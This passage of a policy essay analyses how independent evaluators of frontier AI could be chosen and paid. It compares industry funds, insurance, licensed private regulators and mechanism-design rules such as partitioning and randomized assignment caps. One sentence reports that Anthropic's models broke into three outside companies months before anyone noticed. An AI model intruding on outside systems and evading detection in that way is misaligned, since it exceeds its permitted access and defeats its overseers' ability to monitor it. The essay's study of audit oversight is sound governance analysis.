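The administrator would pay in stages: when the evaluator finishes collecting data, when it delivers a package of evidence that others can inspect, and when it submits the final assessment. To be paid, the evaluator must have used certified staff and either followed its plan or documented and justified any changes. The evaluator would therefore earn the same whatever it found, and the administrator would not need to see the findings. Kalkar and colleagues warn that seeing them might threaten the administrator's impartiality.

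Developers would still control the systems that evaluators need to examine. Under the proposal, an arbitration authority would make binding decisions in disputes over access. An evaluator that could not get the information it needed could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer could not secure a pass by withholding it. These rules deal with the fear of losing access that evaluators described to Bauer-Kahan. They do less about evaluators who hope for a job at the developer, so cooling-off periods would still be useful.

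Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the fund administrator and several of the other bodies in their proposal either do not exist or have no mandate to deal with IVOs.

### Who selects, who pays and who loses

Other proposals divide these roles differently. Under each of them, people harmed by an AI system might sue its developer, so the last column covers the other consequences when an evaluator wrongly clears a dangerous system.

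| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who bears the cost of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory fund | Allocation committee | Developers, through a compulsory fee | The IVO may have to redo the work or lose its designation; the public bears most of the harm |
| Voluntary industry fund | The fund | Developers that choose to contribute, and donors | Mostly the public |
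| Licensed private regulators | The developer | The developer | The regulator may lose its licence; the public bears most of the harm |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, if it does not assess the risk itself | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, up to the limit of its cover |
| Direct government assessment | A public agency | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The public |

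Koivula and Tlaie propose the voluntary version of the fund, to which each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period. Evaluators would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

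The companies could set up such a fund without waiting for a law, but they could also stop paying into it. If three companies contribute and one leaves after a damning report, the fund has less money and the other two have seen that they can leave too. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the initial money, which would give the companies some influence from the start. The main reason to prefer a compulsory fee is that companies could not threaten to stop paying it.

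Direct government assessment would remove the private evaluator or reduce it to a contractor that the state chooses. A public agency does not need repeat business from a developer, but it may still want the country's AI companies to succeed, and it has to hire specialists whom those companies can pay far more. Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that legislatures and regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, and that the public sector is unlikely to build the new testing technology that AI needs.

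Government testing can also be opaque. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reported that people on both sides of the regulation debate opposed it. If the public cannot see how a test works, it has to trust the agency much as it now has to trust the developer.

### Insurers as evaluators

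Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance in place of audits by IVOs that developers select and pay. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk charges too little and then has to pay the claims. A developer might still shop around for the cheapest policy, but the insurer has a financial reason not to be lenient that an auditor usually lacks.

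An insurer can also consider safety benefits that its clients ignore. In another post, the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes her house fire-resistant also protects her neighbors. She doesn't count their benefit when deciding whether to pay for the work, but a company that insures the whole street does. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for a better safety test that no single developer would fund.

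This works only if harm leads to claims. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance is unlikely to make companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law also makes them liable. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers as pulling back from AI and lacking the data on past losses they need to set prices. CSIS recommends a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb.

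CSIS also recommends that governments license IVOs. Insurers may therefore need the independent evaluations that the insurance proposal is supposed to replace. The insurer would then be the evaluator's client. This would be an improvement because the insurer wants an accurate answer, but the insurer would still have to judge the evaluator's competence, as any client does.

Every version of this idea works less well for the largest risks. An insurer can lose no more than its capital, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from a far worse one. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, say that traditional insurance cannot handle the extreme risks of frontier AI. They propose catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. Trout (2024) would have the government cover AI disasters and charge developers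 a risk-based fee for each training run, but he notes that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. The threat of a payout therefore cannot make an evaluator careful about that risk.

### Will competing auditors be fast and cheap?

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, favor a market in private regulators. The government would set the outcomes that AI companies must achieve, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show they achieve those outcomes. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting the government's targets, often with new technology, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions. IVOs are a narrower version of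 this idea.

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks competition among verifiers would make audits worse. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he argues that a verifier whose clients can leave will check the minimum that the government requires and then compete on speed and cost. A developer gains nothing by paying for a slower audit that is more likely to delay a launch.

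A market can punish bad auditors if customers care about the auditors' reputations, as when Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after Enron collapsed. But Scholl points out that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. He also doubts that AI customers will demand strict verification. People buying a building want strict fire codes because they don't want it to burn down. But much of the harm from an AI failure would fall on people other than the customer, who may therefore see light checks as a sign that the developer is concentrating on features.

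Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, has defended the model without answering Scholl by name. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) compare it with the current system. The public learned about the hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 because the companies chose to report them, and no independent institution would otherwise have discovered or confirmed them. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing at the time. Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER AI Act partly because it would create a market for verification and draw engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers into a profession outside the AI companies.

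This is a good argument for having outside verifiers, but it does not show that a developer should choose among them. Clark and Hadfield's earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), addresses the objection more directly. They concede that private regulators selling services to AI companies might help those companies cheat on the government's goals. They answer that regulators would have reason to expose rivals that cheat, and that a government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies.

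The second half of that answer is stronger than the first. A rival can expose a lenient audit only if it can see the evidence, which is usually confidential, and the rival may be just as lenient. Watching ten firms is easier than watching a thousand, but a government with only five licensed regulators may hesitate to close one. Scholl says governments have hesitated in this way with accounting firms. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of these markets, also leaves open whether new regulators could survive without AI companies buying them.

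Fathom's position is closer to Scholl's than his criticism might suggest. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026), Fathom argues that verification should be mandatory where the risk is catastrophic, and that a competitive marketplace "fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one". It criticises an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors rather than use licensed evaluators whose financial independence is protected. It also notes that Anthropic's policy framework calls for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. However, the FRONTIER AI Act would let developers hire the IVOs that audit them.

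Scholl recognises that assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping around, but he worries that it would also remove evaluators' incentive to improve, since a better evaluator would win no extra work. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, evaluators would still compete, but a committee would judge their work in place of the developer. An evaluator with a thorough plan could then win an audit that the developer would have given to someone quicker. This meets Scholl's objection if the committee can recognise a good plan and a competent bidder.

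### What the committee would have to take on trust

The people best able to judge a plan for attacking an AI developer's safeguards come from the same small pool as the evaluators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts a similar problem with private regulators, whose experts may have a financial stake in the industry. It suggests requiring these experts to sell their holdings, keeping people with recent industry jobs off governing boards, and capping the share of staff with industry experience. Each rule would make a committee that judges attack plans more independent, but could also deprive it of people who understand the systems.

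Recusal can leave a committee short of expertise on the audit that most requires it. Suppose only two of five members understand how to monitor AI agents, and both have worked with the strongest bidder for audit Z. If they step aside, three people who know less will decide, but if they stay, the other bidders will reasonably suspect favoritism. Outside advisers could help, but someone would have to check their ties to the bidders too.

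A central committee also gives evaluators a new party to please. An evaluator that falls out with one developer can look for work at another, but one that falls out with the only allocation committee may have nowhere else to go. Hiding the findings from the administrator reduces this pressure, but the designating body still sees them in full, and its quality reviews influence later assignments. If its reviewers came to regard alarming reports as unprofessional, or reassuring ones as naive, evaluators would soon adjust their reports to suit them.

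Bids would also be hard to compare. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, practitioners who mostly serve companies that use AI, rather than frontier developers, describe a field without common standards. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence and a co-author of the fund proposal, says she always has to work out with the client what a good result would be. If each bidder defines success in its own way, the committee will be comparing plans with different standards, and a plan with easier tests may be cheaper. The committee could write the test requirements itself, but it would need considerable expertise.

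Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients cannot tell from the outside which firms can do the work. A firm's staff may have impressive LinkedIn profiles, he said, but "have they ever really done any of this?" An allocation committee faces the same problem. In the three-audit example, C's inflated cyber score would beat B's honest one whether a developer or a committee read it. The committee may be easier to fool, because a developer that has worked with both evaluators knows things about them that their bids don't show.

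Bidding also makes it easier for an evaluator to avoid unwanted work. B can choose not to bid for Y, so it no longer has to understate its skill in cyber or invent a conflict. The committee might then choose C without learning that a better evaluator was available.

A detailed plan is harder to fake than a CV because it shows how the bidder would approach the problem. But a skilled writer can describe an attack that her colleagues cannot carry out, and the specialist who wrote the plan may be busy elsewhere when the audit starts. Paying by milestone would expose an evaluator that failed to deliver, but not one that followed its plan, delivered every document and still missed a flaw that a better evaluator would have found.

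Over time, quality reviews would give the committee a record that the bidders had not written themselves. New firms and anyone bidding for a new kind of audit would have no such record, so the committee would need other evidence of their skill, such as proficiency test results.

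## The case for assignment rules under which lying does not pay

An allocation committee may have no test results or past reviews for a bidder and have to award the audit based on the bidder's own claims. Mechanism designers, who study rules for dealing with people who may lie, suggest changing how the committee uses those claims. Under a suitable rule, an evaluator can do no better by lying than by telling the truth. The theory comes from economics and computer science, and researchers have tested parts of it on data from machine learning conferences.

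### How C beats the usual rule

An assigner who trusts the reports will usually pick the list with the highest total match score. Let s(i, j) be evaluator i's score for audit j, and let a(i) be the audit that evaluator i gets. If each evaluator takes one audit and each audit needs one evaluator, the rule chooses the list a that maximises

Σ s(i, a(i)),

where the sum runs over all evaluators. Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, call this by far the most common objective in matching reviewers to papers, and name NeurIPS and AAAI, two large AI conferences, among its users. Conferences assign several reviewers to each paper, but the principle is the same.

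In the three-audit example, C wants X because of its hidden shares. C's true scores for X, Y and Z are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, but it reports 1.0, 0 and 0. The table shows how this changes the totals of the six possible lists.

| X: biological misuse | Y: cyber | Z: agent monitoring | Total with honest reports | Total with C's false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| A | C | B | 2.1 | 1.4 |
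| B | A | C | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| B | C | A | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| C | A | B | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| C | B | A | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The rule now picks the last list, which appears to be worth 2.1 but is really worth 1.3. Audit X moves from an evaluator that scores 0.9 to one that scores 0.2 and has a stake in the result. A ends up auditing agent monitoring, where its score is 0.3.

C could also tell a less conspicuous lie. It wins X whenever its claimed score for X is more than 0.3 above its claimed score for Y and more than 0.6 above its claimed score for Z. Claims of 0.8 for X, 0.4 for Y and 0.1 for Z would be enough, and they look like the profile of an ordinary biologist.

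A strategyproof rule rules out any such gain. For a given evaluator, let t be its true report, t′ any other report, r the reports of all the other evaluators, f the assignment rule and u the value that the evaluator places on the outcome. The rule is strategyproof if

u(f(t, r)) ≥ u(f(t′, r))

for every evaluator and every possible t, t′ and r. In words, telling the truth is always at least as good for an evaluator as lying, whatever the others report. C's lie breaks this condition, because the truth gets it Z and the lie gets it X, which it prefers.

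Strategyproofness does not guarantee good assignments. A committee could satisfy it by ignoring every report and always sending A to audit Z. A useful rule must also keep most of the expertise that the best list of assignments would have used.

### Letting evaluators choose in turn

One simple strategyproof rule lets evaluators choose in turn, in an order the assigner fixes in advance or draws by lot. The first takes the audit it likes best, the next takes its favorite of those left, and so on. An evaluator that pretended to prefer a different audit would only get one it wants less.

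This rule does not use match scores. Suppose that A and B prefer the audits they are best at, while C wants X because of its shares and otherwise prefers Y to Z. Across the six possible orders, the true total averages 1.73, compared with 2.3 for the best list, and C gets X in three of the six. Drawing the whole list by lot would average 1.67, but C would get X only a third of the time. Letting evaluators choose therefore makes C more likely to audit X than a random draw would, even though C never lies.

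According to *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (2014), letting participants choose in random order guarantees a share of the best possible total value that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of participants. Quadrupling the number of evaluators would therefore halve the guarantee, and no truthful rule has a guarantee that shrinks more slowly. *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money* (2011) explains why a random order can do so badly. Nearly all the value may depend on one participant getting one item, and someone else will probably take it first. An audit that only one evaluator can do well would be such a case.

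The result is better if participants only care whether a job is acceptable. Adamczyk, Sankowski and Zhang (2014), in *Efficiency of Truthful and Symmetric Mechanisms in One-sided Matching*, prove that a random order then keeps at least a third of the maximum on average. A fixed order can be much worse. *Fair metric distortion for matching with preferences* (2025), which measures outcomes as distances, finds that the worst-off participant's distance can exceed the best achievable by a factor that grows like 2^n. This happens when each participant takes the item that the next one needed.

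All of these figures measure how much the participants benefit from the assignment. They don't guarantee anything about audit quality unless evaluators happen to want the work they are good at.

### Scores that evaluators cannot inflate

An assignment rule can use match scores safely only if it stops evaluators from inflating them. Dughmi and Ghosh (2010), in *Truthful Assignment without Money*, show how hard this is without payments. In their basic model, each participant privately knows how much a job is worth to it and can report any number. With one job and several candidates, no truthful rule has a better guarantee than drawing lots, because if a higher number improved a candidate's chances, every candidate would report the highest number it could.

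They get stronger results by assuming that the values are public and that participants can lie only about which jobs they are able to do. In their example, a group divides up tasks, and everyone knows how skilled each person is, but only that person knows which times and places suit her. In AI audits, the equivalent would be for someone other than the evaluator to set the match scores and for the evaluator to report only whether it is available.

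Even here, an evaluator can gain by lying under the usual rule. Suppose Ann is worth slightly more than 1 on the first task and exactly 1 on the second, while Ben is worth 1 on the first and cannot do the second. The total is highest when Ben gets the first task and Ann the second. But Ann prefers the first, so she claims that she cannot do the second either, and the rule gives her the first. Ben gets nothing, and the total falls from 2 to just over 1.

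Dughmi and Ghosh replace it with a greedy rule. The assigner ranks all pairs of participants and tasks by their public value, then goes down the ranking and accepts each pair if the participant says it can do the task and both are still free. Ann would get the first task without lying. The rule can lose some value, as it does here by leaving Ben idle, but it always achieves at least half of the best possible total. No truthful rule can guarantee more than half without using chance, or more than about 91% with it.

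In the three-audit example, the greedy rule picks A for X (0.9), then B for Y (0.8), then C for Z (0.6), which is the best assignment. C cannot get X, because it can no longer claim a score of 1.0 there. But the proof assumes that participants want the jobs where their public value is highest. B could still escape audit Y by saying it is unavailable, and the total would fall to 2.1, just as it did when B understated its skill.

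In more recent work, the assigner has a forecast of the best list. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (2024) describes a rule that lets the assigner choose how much to trust the forecast. At one setting, the rule keeps at least 80% of the best total if the forecast is right and at least 20% if it is badly wrong. Participants cannot gain by lying, even as a group. A committee could base its forecast on past audits, but a new kind of audit would have no past examples to use.

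### Why auctions do not reveal expertise

If money can change hands, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction is economists' standard way to get truthful reports. In the simplest version, evaluators state what an audit would cost them, the one with the lowest figure wins, and the buyer pays it the second-lowest figure. Suppose audit Y would cost B $200,000 and C $250,000. If both report truthfully, B wins and receives $250,000. B cannot raise its pay by overstating its cost, because C's figure sets the price, and if B claimed more than $250,000 it would lose a profitable job. C would have to claim less than $200,000 to win, and would then receive only $200,000 for work that costs it $250,000.

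This works because each bidder reports a cost that it bears itself. An evaluator's expertise, by contrast, mostly benefits the committee and the public. Suppose the committee values an audit at $1 million times the match score and picks the bidder offering the largest gain, meaning value minus cost. With honest scores of 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C, B offers a gain of $600,000 and C offers $450,000. B wins and receives a VCG payment of $350,000, the highest cost at which it would still have won.

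The payment formula removes any reason to lie about cost, but an evaluator can still profit by lying about quality. Suppose C now claims a score of 1.0. Its apparent gain rises to $750,000, so it wins, and the same formula pays it $400,000, which gives it a profit of $150,000. The committee pays $50,000 more than it would have paid B and gets a worse audit.

An auction can even favor the most conflicted bidder. If C expects its shares to gain $500,000 from a favorable verdict on X, it would do a $250,000 audit for free. A bid of zero would be truthful in the economist's sense, since it is the lowest price C would accept. C would win an auction decided on price alone.

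Prices are more useful once someone else has checked for conflicts and established the bidders' skill. Kalkar and colleagues propose a committee that would likewise compare prices last.

Some designers have also tried to pay for quality. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) mentions proposals that combine a VCG auction with peer prediction, which rewards a reviewer for agreeing with reference raters. That approach needs several people to judge the same thing, but an AI audit often has only one evaluator. It might also strengthen the monoculture that worries Kalkar and colleagues, because an evaluator who noticed a danger the others missed could lose money by reporting it.

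### Splitting evaluators who judge one another

Truthful rules are more promising for a different task, licensing independent verification organisations. The public agency that issues the licences has to decide which applicants are competent, and the people best able to judge an applicant often work for other applicants. The agency could ask the applicants to assess one another, but each would then have a reason to underrate its rivals.

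People do act on this incentive. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2016 *PNAS* experiment on peer review of art, which found that competition led reviewers to behave strategically and made their evaluations less fair.

Partitioning removes the incentive. Suppose that four organisations, P, Q, R and S, apply for two licences. If each ranks the other three and the top two win, P can improve its chances by putting its strongest rival last. Instead, the agency can proceed as follows:

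1. It puts P and Q in one group, and R and S in the other.
2. It reserves one licence for each group.
3. It asks P and Q to judge R and S, and asks R and S to judge P and Q.
4. It decides each group's licence using only the judgements from the other group.

P now competes only with Q, and nothing P says affects that contest. But the agency loses some flexibility, because if P and Q are the two best applicants, it must choose R or S over one of them.

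Xu and colleagues extend this method to conferences, where a reviewer may have written several papers and a paper may have several authors. Their algorithm, Divide-and-Rank, starts from a conflict graph, which links each reviewer to every paper they have a conflict with, such as one they wrote. It splits the reviewers and papers into two halves of roughly equal size, keeping any that are linked, directly or indirectly, in the same half. Reviewers in each half then judge only papers from the other. The algorithm ranks the two sets of papers separately and interleaves the rankings at positions that do not depend on the reviews.

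Their strict definition of strategyproofness requires that changing only one reviewer's reviews never changes the final rank of any paper with which that reviewer has a conflict, so the reviewer cannot help or harm those papers by changing what they write.

Divide-and-Rank provably meets this definition whenever such a split exists and each half has enough reviewers for the other half's papers. For example, if each paper needs three reviews and each reviewer can write six, each half can have at most two papers for every reviewer in the other. The algorithm also satisfies a property called group unanimity. If the papers fall into two sets, and every reviewer ranks the papers she read from the first set above those she read from the second, the final ranking must place a paper from the first set above one from the second whenever at least one reviewer read both.

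Interleaving can misplace a paper if one half is much stronger than the other. Xu and colleagues show that large errors are unlikely when there are many papers and their quality is unrelated to the split. But their result gives no guarantee for small groups. With twelve applicants, about the size of the AI Evaluator Forum, split into equal halves, their formula allows an error of up to 24 places at 95% confidence, which is twice the number of places in the ranking.

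A workable split also requires the conflict graph to divide into small clusters. Xu and colleagues tested this on the 489 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2017. The largest cluster contained 133 papers and 371 authors. When they removed the 50 authors with the most papers (3.5% of the total) from the reviewer pool, the largest cluster shrank to 18 papers.

AI evaluators would probably be harder to separate. Bak-Coleman traced shared board members, advisers and funders among them, and if each counts as a conflict, most of the field might form one cluster. The agency could use the conference's remedy of barring the best-connected individuals from judging while letting their organisations apply. Shared funders would be harder to deal with because they link whole organisations.

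### What the split costs in expertise

Under a split, reviewers cannot judge work from their own half, so some of the best matches become impossible. Dhull and colleagues calculate how much total match quality remains. In their main model, each participant submits one piece of work and reviews k others.

A random split into halves keeps, on average, at least half of the best total, because any given reviewer and submission have a slightly better than even chance of landing in different halves. A carefully chosen split can do better, but no method can guarantee more than (k + 1)/(2k + 1) of the best total. With one review each (k = 1), that limit is two-thirds, and with three it is four-sevenths, or about 57%.

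An example with three organisations shows the limit for one review each. Suppose that only P can judge Q, only Q can judge R and only R can judge P. However the agency divides them into two groups, at least two end up in the same group, so the agency loses at least one of the three good matches.

Dhull and colleagues give algorithms that reach this limit. When each participant writes more than one review, the number of participants has to divide evenly, and finding the best split for a particular set of scores is computationally hard. That difficulty matters for a conference with thousands of papers, but twelve organisations can be split into equal halves in only 462 ways, so a computer could try them all.

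The agency could also keep all the expertise by using 2k + 1 groups instead of two. With one review each, that means three groups, so P, Q and R could each have their own. But each group is a separate contest, so the more groups there are, the less the agency can compare applicants with one another.

The losses on real conference data were much smaller than the worst case:

| Test on ICLR 2018 data | Loss of total match quality |
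|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Divide-and-Rank | About 11% |
| Dhull and colleagues, one author per paper, one review each, best method | Under 1% |
| Dhull and colleagues, one author per paper, random split | Under 20% |
| Dhull and colleagues, real authorship | 11.7% |
| Dhull and colleagues, real authorship, without the 53 most prolific authors as reviewers | 8.9% |

Neither team knew who the conference's reviewers were, so both used its authors as stand-ins. Their match scores compare the text of a paper with a reviewer's publications, so a loss of 11% means reviewers had written on somewhat less similar subjects. Neither team measured whether the reviews got worse. Dhull and colleagues did check whether their methods had put all the strong papers in one group, and found similar review scores across groups.

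A conference with 911 papers can usually find another reviewer who knows the subject, but the field of AI evaluation is far smaller. If only two organisations know how to audit the monitoring of internal agents and they are put in the same group, neither can judge the other. The worst-case limits may therefore be a better guide than the conference averages.

One submission could also be matched very badly even when the average match is good. Dhull and colleagues consider an assigner who tries to make the worst match as good as possible. They construct cases in which an unrestricted assignment gives every submission a competent reviewer, but every split into two halves leaves some submission with a reviewer who has no relevant expertise. An agency that licenses safety evaluators should worry about this more than a conference does, because one incompetent licensee could clear a dangerous system.

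### What no rule can achieve

Combining the judgements in a cleverer way may not let an agency avoid the split, because Xu and colleagues prove that several natural requirements are incompatible. One is pairwise unanimity: if everyone who has compared P with Q prefers P, then P must finish above Q. Suppose one reviewer puts P above Q, another puts Q above R, and a third puts R above P, and nobody else has compared them. Each preference is unanimous among those who made the comparison, but no ranking can satisfy all three, even if every reviewer is honest.

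That problem goes away if every reviewer ranks every applicant, but then strategyproofness conflicts with pairwise unanimity, the requirement that a rule rank one applicant above another whenever every reviewer does. Xu and colleagues show that in this setting no rule can satisfy pairwise unanimity and also guarantee that, for each reviewer, there is at least one applicant whose position that reviewer cannot affect. An agency would want a much stronger guarantee, that no reviewer can affect their own position.

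They also suspect that the split is unavoidable. They prove that no rule can combine group unanimity with even this weak form of strategyproofness in a small case with three reviewers whose workloads overlap in a chain, and they conjecture that the same is true much more generally when reviews connect all the papers.

Rules for choosing a single winner have a similar limitation. Researchers call a selection rule impartial if no candidate's nominations affect that candidate's chance of winning. Suppose P and Q nominate each other and the rule picks P. If Q withdraws its nomination, impartiality requires that Q still lose, so P wins with no nominations even though Q has one.

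Using randomness helps somewhat. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) describes a rule that goes through the candidates in random order and keeps a provisional leader. Each new candidate replaces the leader if it has more nominations from the candidates before it than the leader does, not counting any nomination the leader made. On average, the winner has at least half as many nominations as the most nominated candidate, and no impartial rule can guarantee more.

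The paper adds an outside prediction of the winner. If each candidate nominates exactly one other, the rule can put the predicted winner last in the order, so that almost everyone else's nominations count. The rule then selects the most popular candidate if the prediction is right, and still achieves the one-half guarantee if the prediction is wrong. A licensing agency could use its staff's ranking as the prediction, and the guarantee would limit the damage if the staff were ignorant or biased.

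### Stakes outside the contest

Partitioning stops P from using its judgements to win its own contest, but P may also care about other contests. After the agency issues the licences, P will compete for audits with whichever of R and S gets the other licence, so P has a reason to recommend the weaker of the two. A conference author has less to gain from recommending a weaker paper, because authors whose papers are accepted do not then bid for the same contracts.

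Share ownership creates the same difficulty. Suppose evaluator C owns shares in the company that audit X will examine. An allocation committee asks evaluators to rank one another's bids and puts C in a group that does not compete for X. C can still recommend the most lenient bidder for X and profit when the shares rise. The rule is strategyproof only if C cares about nothing except its own bids.

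Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, study what happens when participants also care who else wins. In their model, a planner wants to pick one qualified candidate. The candidates all know who is qualified, but the planner does not. Any two candidates may be friends, enemies or neutral. Each candidate wants above all to win, and otherwise prefers a friend to a neutral candidate and a neutral candidate to an enemy.

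If the planner knows who is neutral towards whom, a simple rule can work. The planner considers only reports from people who are neutral towards the candidate they report on, rejects any candidate who gets a negative one, and draws lots among the rest. Nobody can then use a report to help themselves or a friend, or to hurt an enemy. The planner will always find a qualified candidate, if there is one, as long as every two candidates have at least one neutral acquaintance in common.

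If the planner does not know these relationships and there are at least four candidates, Bloch and colleagues prove that no rule can both ensure that lying does not pay and always select a qualified candidate when one exists. Asking participants to report their friends and enemies does not solve the problem, because they can lie about those too. The planner has to settle for rules that improve the odds, such as picking two candidates at random and letting the others vote between them. If each candidate has a 60% chance of being qualified, this succeeds at most 84% of the time, compared with 60% for picking one at random.

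The model is simpler than AI auditing, where evaluators may not know how competent their rivals are, but it suggests that an assigner who wants a truthful rule still needs to know about the participants' ties. Declarations and checks on shareholdings would therefore still be needed, and C has as much reason as before to hide its shares.

Peer judgement could also make evaluators more alike. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reviews research on schemes in which applicants assess one another, including a pilot at the US National Science Foundation. It cites Naghizadeh and Liu, who argued that the pilot's process favoured uncontroversial proposals. In licensing, an organisation with an unusual view of AI risk might score poorly with its peers even if none of them lied.

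Naghizadeh and Liu also found that as few as two applicants working together could do significant harm. Partitioning has the same weakness, because strategyproofness protects only against someone who lies alone. If P and R are in different groups, each helps decide the other's contest. They can agree to praise each other, and both can win licences they would have lost with honest reports.

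## Random assignment and the detection of collusion

The truthful rules described so far work only if evaluators act alone and care only about their own assignments. An assigner who doubts this can accept that some evaluators will lie and pursue the weaker goal of limiting how much they can gain from any lie. The simplest way is to make the assignment partly random, so that even a perfect lie may fail.

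*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for scientific conferences. Its method makes no assumption about why a reviewer might lie, whether to praise a friend's paper or to get a rival's rejected. In AI audits, the same method would protect against evaluators with hidden shares, a promised job or a grudge.

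### Capping the chance of every pairing

The method has two steps. The assigner first chooses probabilities, then draws an actual assignment from them.

Let s(i, j) be evaluator i's match score for audit j, as before, and let p(i, j) be the probability that evaluator i gets audit j. The assigner chooses the probabilities that maximise the expected total match score,

Σ s(i, j) p(i, j),

where the sum runs over all pairs, subject to three conditions:

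- 0 ≤ p(i, j) ≤ q for every pair
- Σⱼ p(i, j) ≤ k for every evaluator
- Σᵢ p(i, j) = ℓ for every audit

The assigner sets the cap q, a number between 0 and 1. No evaluator's chance of being assigned any particular audit can exceed q, whatever it reports. The other two conditions limit each evaluator to at most k audits and give each audit exactly ℓ evaluators. In the three-audit example, k and ℓ are both 1. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. With q = 1, the method gives the same result as the usual rule.

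The assigner cannot draw each pair of evaluator and audit independently, because an audit might end up with no evaluator. Instead, a computer looks for a loop of pairs whose probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. It alternately raises and lowers the probabilities around the loop by the same amount, which keeps the total for every evaluator and every audit the same, until at least one probability reaches 0 or 1. It chooses at random which alternate pairs to raise and which to lower, with odds that leave each pair's overall chance unchanged. It repeats this until every probability is 0 or 1.

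Suppose q is 0.5 in the three-audit example. With honest reports, the best probabilities are:

| Evaluator | X: biological misuse | Y: cyber | Z: agent monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each of the six possible pairings has probability 0.5, so the expected total score is 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) = 1.95. The pairings form a single loop, so one coin toss determines all three assignments. If it lands heads, A, B and C get audits X, Y and Z respectively, for a total of 2.3. If it lands tails, they get Z, X and Y, for a total of 1.6.

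Now C tells its earlier lie and claims scores of 1.0, 0 and 0. The best probabilities become:

| Evaluator | X: biological misuse | Y: cyber | Z: agent monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

C gets X half the time, and the true expected total is 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.6) = 1.7. The coin flip now produces either the best of the six possible lists, with a total of 2.3, or the worst, with a total of 1.1.

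| Rule | Total with honest reports | True total after C's lie | C's chance of X after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Cap of 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The cap lowers match quality by 0.35 when everyone is honest and raises it by 0.4 when C lies. On match quality alone, the cap would be worthwhile only if C lied at least 47% of the time. The stronger reason to use it is that it halves the risk of a shareholder auditing its own investment, which the match scores do not measure.

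C still gains by lying, because the truth would give it no chance of X. But if C expects its shares to gain $500,000 from a favorable verdict, the cap reduces the average value of the lie to $250,000. A penalty for false reports would then need to be only half as large, or half as likely, to deter C.

The assigner can also set a different cap for each pair. A cap of 0 is recusal, and intermediate caps can suit ties that are too weak to justify recusal but too strong to ignore. If the committee capped only C's chance of X, at 0.5, honest reports would still produce the best list, with a total of 2.3, and C's lie would reduce the true expected total only to 1.8. But the committee would have to suspect that tie, which C has hidden. A uniform cap gives up more of the expected total because it guards against ties that nobody knows about.

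### How the cap performed in a simulation

Jecmen and colleagues tested their method on the ICLR 2018 match scores that Xu and colleagues had reconstructed, which covered 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. Each paper needed three reviewers, and each reviewer could take up to six papers. The scores reflected only text, so the researchers added simulated bids. A bid is a reviewer's statement of how much they want to review a paper, and conference organisers use it to raise or lower the match score.

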